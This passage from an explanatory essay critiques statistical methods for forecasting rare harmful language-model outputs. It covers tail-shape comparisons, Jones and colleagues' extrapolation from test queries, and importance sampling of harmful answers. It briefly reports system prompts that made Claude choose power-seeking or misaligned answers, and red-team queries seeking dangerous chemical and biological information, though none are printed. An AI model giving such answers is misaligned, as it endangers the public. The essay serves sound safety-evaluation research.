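Zhou acknowledges much of this, describing the result as no detected effect in the one available pair rather than proof that none exists. Halving the tolerances for the average and the tail size leaves no matched pairs, and doubling them gives three, none of which shows a difference. Zhou also argues that the changes of plan made a positive finding less likely, so the negative verdict is conservative. That would be a good defence of a claimed difference, but changes that reduce the comparison's power weaken the evidence for a claim that shape adds nothing. Each model would have to complete 157,000 prompts for the top 1% to contain 1,570 exceedances.

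The study covers one benchmark, but Zhou also tried a second score on the same texts. This score measures how improbable each continuation is under Qwen, and it has no upper limit. The generalised Pareto distribution failed the fit check for every model at all three thresholds reported. Examples from the upper tail include computer code and website boilerplate, so the tail probably mixes several kinds of text.

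No pair of real models has yet passed all five checks. The simulations show that the final rule can detect a true difference, but they test only the comparison of the two estimates. They use exact generalised Pareto data with no scores below the threshold, so they leave out the checks on averages, tail size, fit and stability. It is unknown how often the full procedure would discard a real difference, but the calculation for the stability check suggests it could be often.

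### A study with the opposite conclusion

Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, reports that models do differ in the tails of their error severity. The study tested 21 open models on 10,000 factual questions and rated the severity of each error from 0 to 4, in steps of 0.5. For each model, it then fitted b, a slope used in earthquake research, by taking the number of errors of severity m or more to be proportional to 10^(−bm). Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but non-overlapping intervals for b.

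This doesn't contradict the toxicity study, because b, unlike ξ, doesn't measure the tail's shape. The formula describes an exponential tail, for which ξ is zero for any b. Wang estimates b from the average severity of errors above a cut-off, so a smaller b means only that those errors are more severe on average. Wang matched models on error rate, whereas Zhou matched them on average score and tail size before comparing shapes. Wang's comparison shows that an error rate leaves out severity, which an average severity score could also show.

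These results also depend on the choice of cut-off. Wang let the software pick a separate one for each model. For the pair that the paper highlights, which is based on ratings by language models, the software chose 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which keeps all 5,548 errors, and 2.5 for Ministral 14B, which keeps 231. The two slopes therefore describe different parts of the scale. With one cut-off for all models, the number of distinguishable pairs was 22 at 1.5, 38 at 2.0, 27 at 2.5 and 2 at 3.0. A common cut-off of 1.5 also reversed the paper's conclusion about model size. Larger models of the standard "dense" design tended to have heavier tails with separate cut-offs (a correlation of −0.56 between size and b), but lighter ones with the common cut-off (+0.84).

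## Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Unlike a comparison of tail shapes, a forecast of the next extreme value can be checked against a known answer. Language models are well suited to such checks because a developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then release it to people who send billions. If one query in 100,000 produces a dangerous answer, the test will probably miss it, but users will get such answers after release.

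In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for early signs of rare failures in queries that the model handles safely. A model's answers to the same query vary, so it may occasionally answer one that it nearly always refuses. The chance p that a query produces a given behaviour is its "elicitation probability". This can differ between queries by many orders of magnitude, and the highest values in a test show how close the model came to failing.

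### Ten points and a line

The forecast has four steps.

1. Convert the p of each of the m test queries to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). This rises with p and has no upper limit.
2. Take the ten highest scores. Estimate the share of all queries that score above the i-th highest as i/(m + 1).
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of those shares by least squares: ln Pr(score > ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
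4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)). (The published formula has the wrong sign for b.)

On this line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose one test query in 100 has a p above 10^(−8) and one in 1,000 has a p above 10^(−6). The size of the exponent falls from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, so the forecast p is 10^(−4.5) for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 10^(−3.4) for the worst of 100,000.

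### Scored against held-out queries

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics, all seeking dangerous chemical or biological information. They scored each query by the probability that the tested model would reply with one particular harmful sentence, since this probability takes little computation. From these queries they drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, so the forecasts covered between 10 and 900 times as many queries as the tests. They tested two versions of Claude and the base models behind them.

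In a second experiment, they wrote 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and measured how likely each was to make Claude pick a power-seeking or similarly misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question.

The baseline is a normal distribution fitted to all the test scores. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

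| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p, harmful sentence | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Share of queries with p above a set level | 0.80 | 3.66 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Highest p, single multiple-choice question | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Highest p, sets of ten questions | 0.10 | 0.14 |

As with the Danish fire losses, the curve fitted to all the data does worse. But the line is also imprecise, with an average error of 1.67 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 47. Its forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so for the average to be that high, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average. With larger tests of 1,000 queries, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, depending on the size of the deployment.

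The errors for multiple-choice questions are much smaller partly because the same misfit in the line changes p by a smaller factor when the behaviour is more common. Raising ψ by 0.1 moves a p of 10^(−6) to 10^(−5.4), nearly a factor of four, but it moves a p of 0.5 only to 0.53.

Luck in the choice of test queries accounts for much of the error. Jones and colleagues forecast the share of queries above a set level. Averaging these forecasts over many test sets reduced the error from 0.80 to 0.38, but a developer with only one test set can't do this.

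In a smaller but more direct test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted how often an answer contained a key piece of the harmful information. The forecast's average error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. When p stayed below 0.5 in the test but passed it in deployment, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

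The forecasts were less helpful for choosing which of two models should write attack queries on a fixed budget. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, choosing by forecast was right 79% of the time.

### If the tail is not exponential

The method assumes that ψ has an exponential tail. Jones and colleagues support this by arguing that maxima often have a Gumbel limit, but the maxima of normal and lognormal scores also have that limit, even though the tails of those scores are not straight on this plot. A better argument applies when p is near 1, where ψ behaves like the logit of a toxicity score and turns a bounded tail into an exponential one. Most of the harmful-sentence probabilities are far too small for this argument.

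The next table shows the forecast error that a wrong assumption causes. For each distribution, the forecast extends a line through the levels that one score in 100 and one in 1,000 exceed. The table gives the ratio of this forecast to the true level.

| True tail of the scores | One in 10,000 | One in 100,000 | One in a million | One in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.28 |
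| Exponential | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lognormal, s = 1 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Pareto, ν = 3 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

If the tail is heavier than assumed, the forecast will be too low, and the shortfall grows the further the forecast extrapolates beyond the test data. Assuming too heavy a tail is the safer mistake, because it makes the forecast too high.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, calculated that the method tends to forecast too high even when the tail is exactly exponential, because a line through ten points tends to rise too fast. When the deployment is 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast equals the score expected from a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one. At a ratio of 1,000, that factor is 9.6. This may explain why only 34% of the forecasts of the highest p for the harmful sentence were too low, and why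 Jones and colleagues saw overestimates grow with the length of the forecast.

A small test can also miss the kind of query that causes the worst failures, just as a random sample of strategies can miss the region that the winner comes from. If two queries in a million are of that kind, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1 in 500 chance of including one, while a deployment of a million has an 86% chance of including at least one. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two query distributions can be almost identical by the usual overall measures, such as KL divergence, and still differ by any amount far enough into the tail.

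They also tried the method on real messages that people had sent to chatbots and that a moderation system had marked as toxic. The score was the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test messages, the forecast was too low for all eleven open models, and the highest p was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Those factors don't represent typical performance, because they come from the deployment size that was worst for each model, and 44 messages is less than half the smallest test that Jones and colleagues used.

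This kind of error doesn't shrink steadily as the test gets larger. For a similar score, with the deployment always ten times the size of the test, the average forecast was clearly too low with 1,000 test messages, roughly right with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000.

To improve the forecasts, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model until its highest scores lie closer to a line. On the toxic messages, a cautious version of this training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and left ordinary replies intact. An earlier, stronger version also improved the forecasts, but the resulting models replied mostly in asterisks.

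### Measuring one chance in 10,000

The forecast requires p, the probability of a harmful answer, for each test query. The fixed harmful sentence is only a stand-in for all the harmful answers a model could give. Estimating p by sampling answers directly takes many samples when p is small. If p is 10^(−4), 500 answers will contain no harmful one 95% of the time.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They draw k answers from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the modification:

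estimate of p = (1/k) · sum over the harmful answers of (probability under the original ÷ probability under the copy)

If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of an answer. The estimate is correct on average if the copy can produce every answer the original can, but it is noisy if the two models differ too much. Angell and colleagues therefore searched for a copy that kept the noise low. They matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

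That comparison can't confirm the smallest published estimates, some of which are as low as 5 × 10^(−12). Angell and colleagues left out queries for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, and at a p of 10^(−4), that many samples contain only one on average.

The ordinary samples show that testing one answer per query can miss much of a model's harmful behaviour. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could also change p by several orders of magnitude.

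Angell and colleagues then made a forecast of their own. They took 309 requests with 25 rewordings each, 7,725 queries in all, and used a random 30% to predict the worst p in samples from the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with p at or below τ, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

They report a close match on a graph, but their task is much easier than the one Jones and colleagues set. The second group of queries is only 2.3 times as large as the first. The method also doesn't fit a tail, so it gives a probability of zero for any τ above the highest p in the test, however large n is. Nearly every "unseen" query is a rewording of one in the test, because the chance that all 25 rewordings of a request fall outside the test is 0.7^25, or about one in 7,500. The result is therefore better evidence for the estimates of p than for extrapolation.

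### Why a maximum is easier to predict than an index

Jones and colleagues set ξ to zero for ψ instead of estimating it, and use the data only to estimate the height and slope of a line. Estimating ξ as well from ten exceedances would give a standard error of about 0.32, and an interval that covers everything from a tail with an upper limit to one with infinite variance.

The data also fix the height of the tail at the edge of the sample, so a wrong shape adds error only between there and the target. The stable law with ν = 1.8 and Student's t with ν = 3, which were hard to tell apart in the stock-price case, differ by a factor of 1.2 at the one-in-1,000 level and 5.5 at one in a million. Someone who confuses the two can still forecast the right order of magnitude at short range, but will be wrong about whether the variance is infinite at any range.

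Random error limits the accuracy of a forecast even if the tail is exactly exponential. The best estimate of the slope from ten points has a standard error of a third of its value. In a forecast from 1,000 queries to 100,000, an error of that size has the same effect as misjudging the size of the deployment by a factor of ten in either direction. In the example with exponents of 8 and 6, the forecast is 10^(−3.4), and the range within one standard error is 10^(−4.5) to 10^(−2.5). For a forecast to a billion queries, the factor is about 200, and the range for the worst query is roughly 1% to 28%.

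Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasting for billions of queries "only requires slightly more extrapolation". But going from a test of 1,000 queries to billions means extrapolating by six orders of magnitude, and their checks cover just under three. The evidence supports using the line to make rough forecasts for up to about 100,000 queries from a test of about 1,000, provided the later queries come from the same source. A developer with 100,000 scored queries can check this by fitting the line to a random 1,000 and comparing the forecast with the rest.

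A good estimate of the slope doesn't help if the source changes. In the study of factual errors, Wang fitted the slope b to each model's errors on easy questions and used it to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The average slopes were nearly equal, at 0.92 for easy questions and 0.96 for hard ones. But only 4 of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the true count. The other 17 were too low because hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity.
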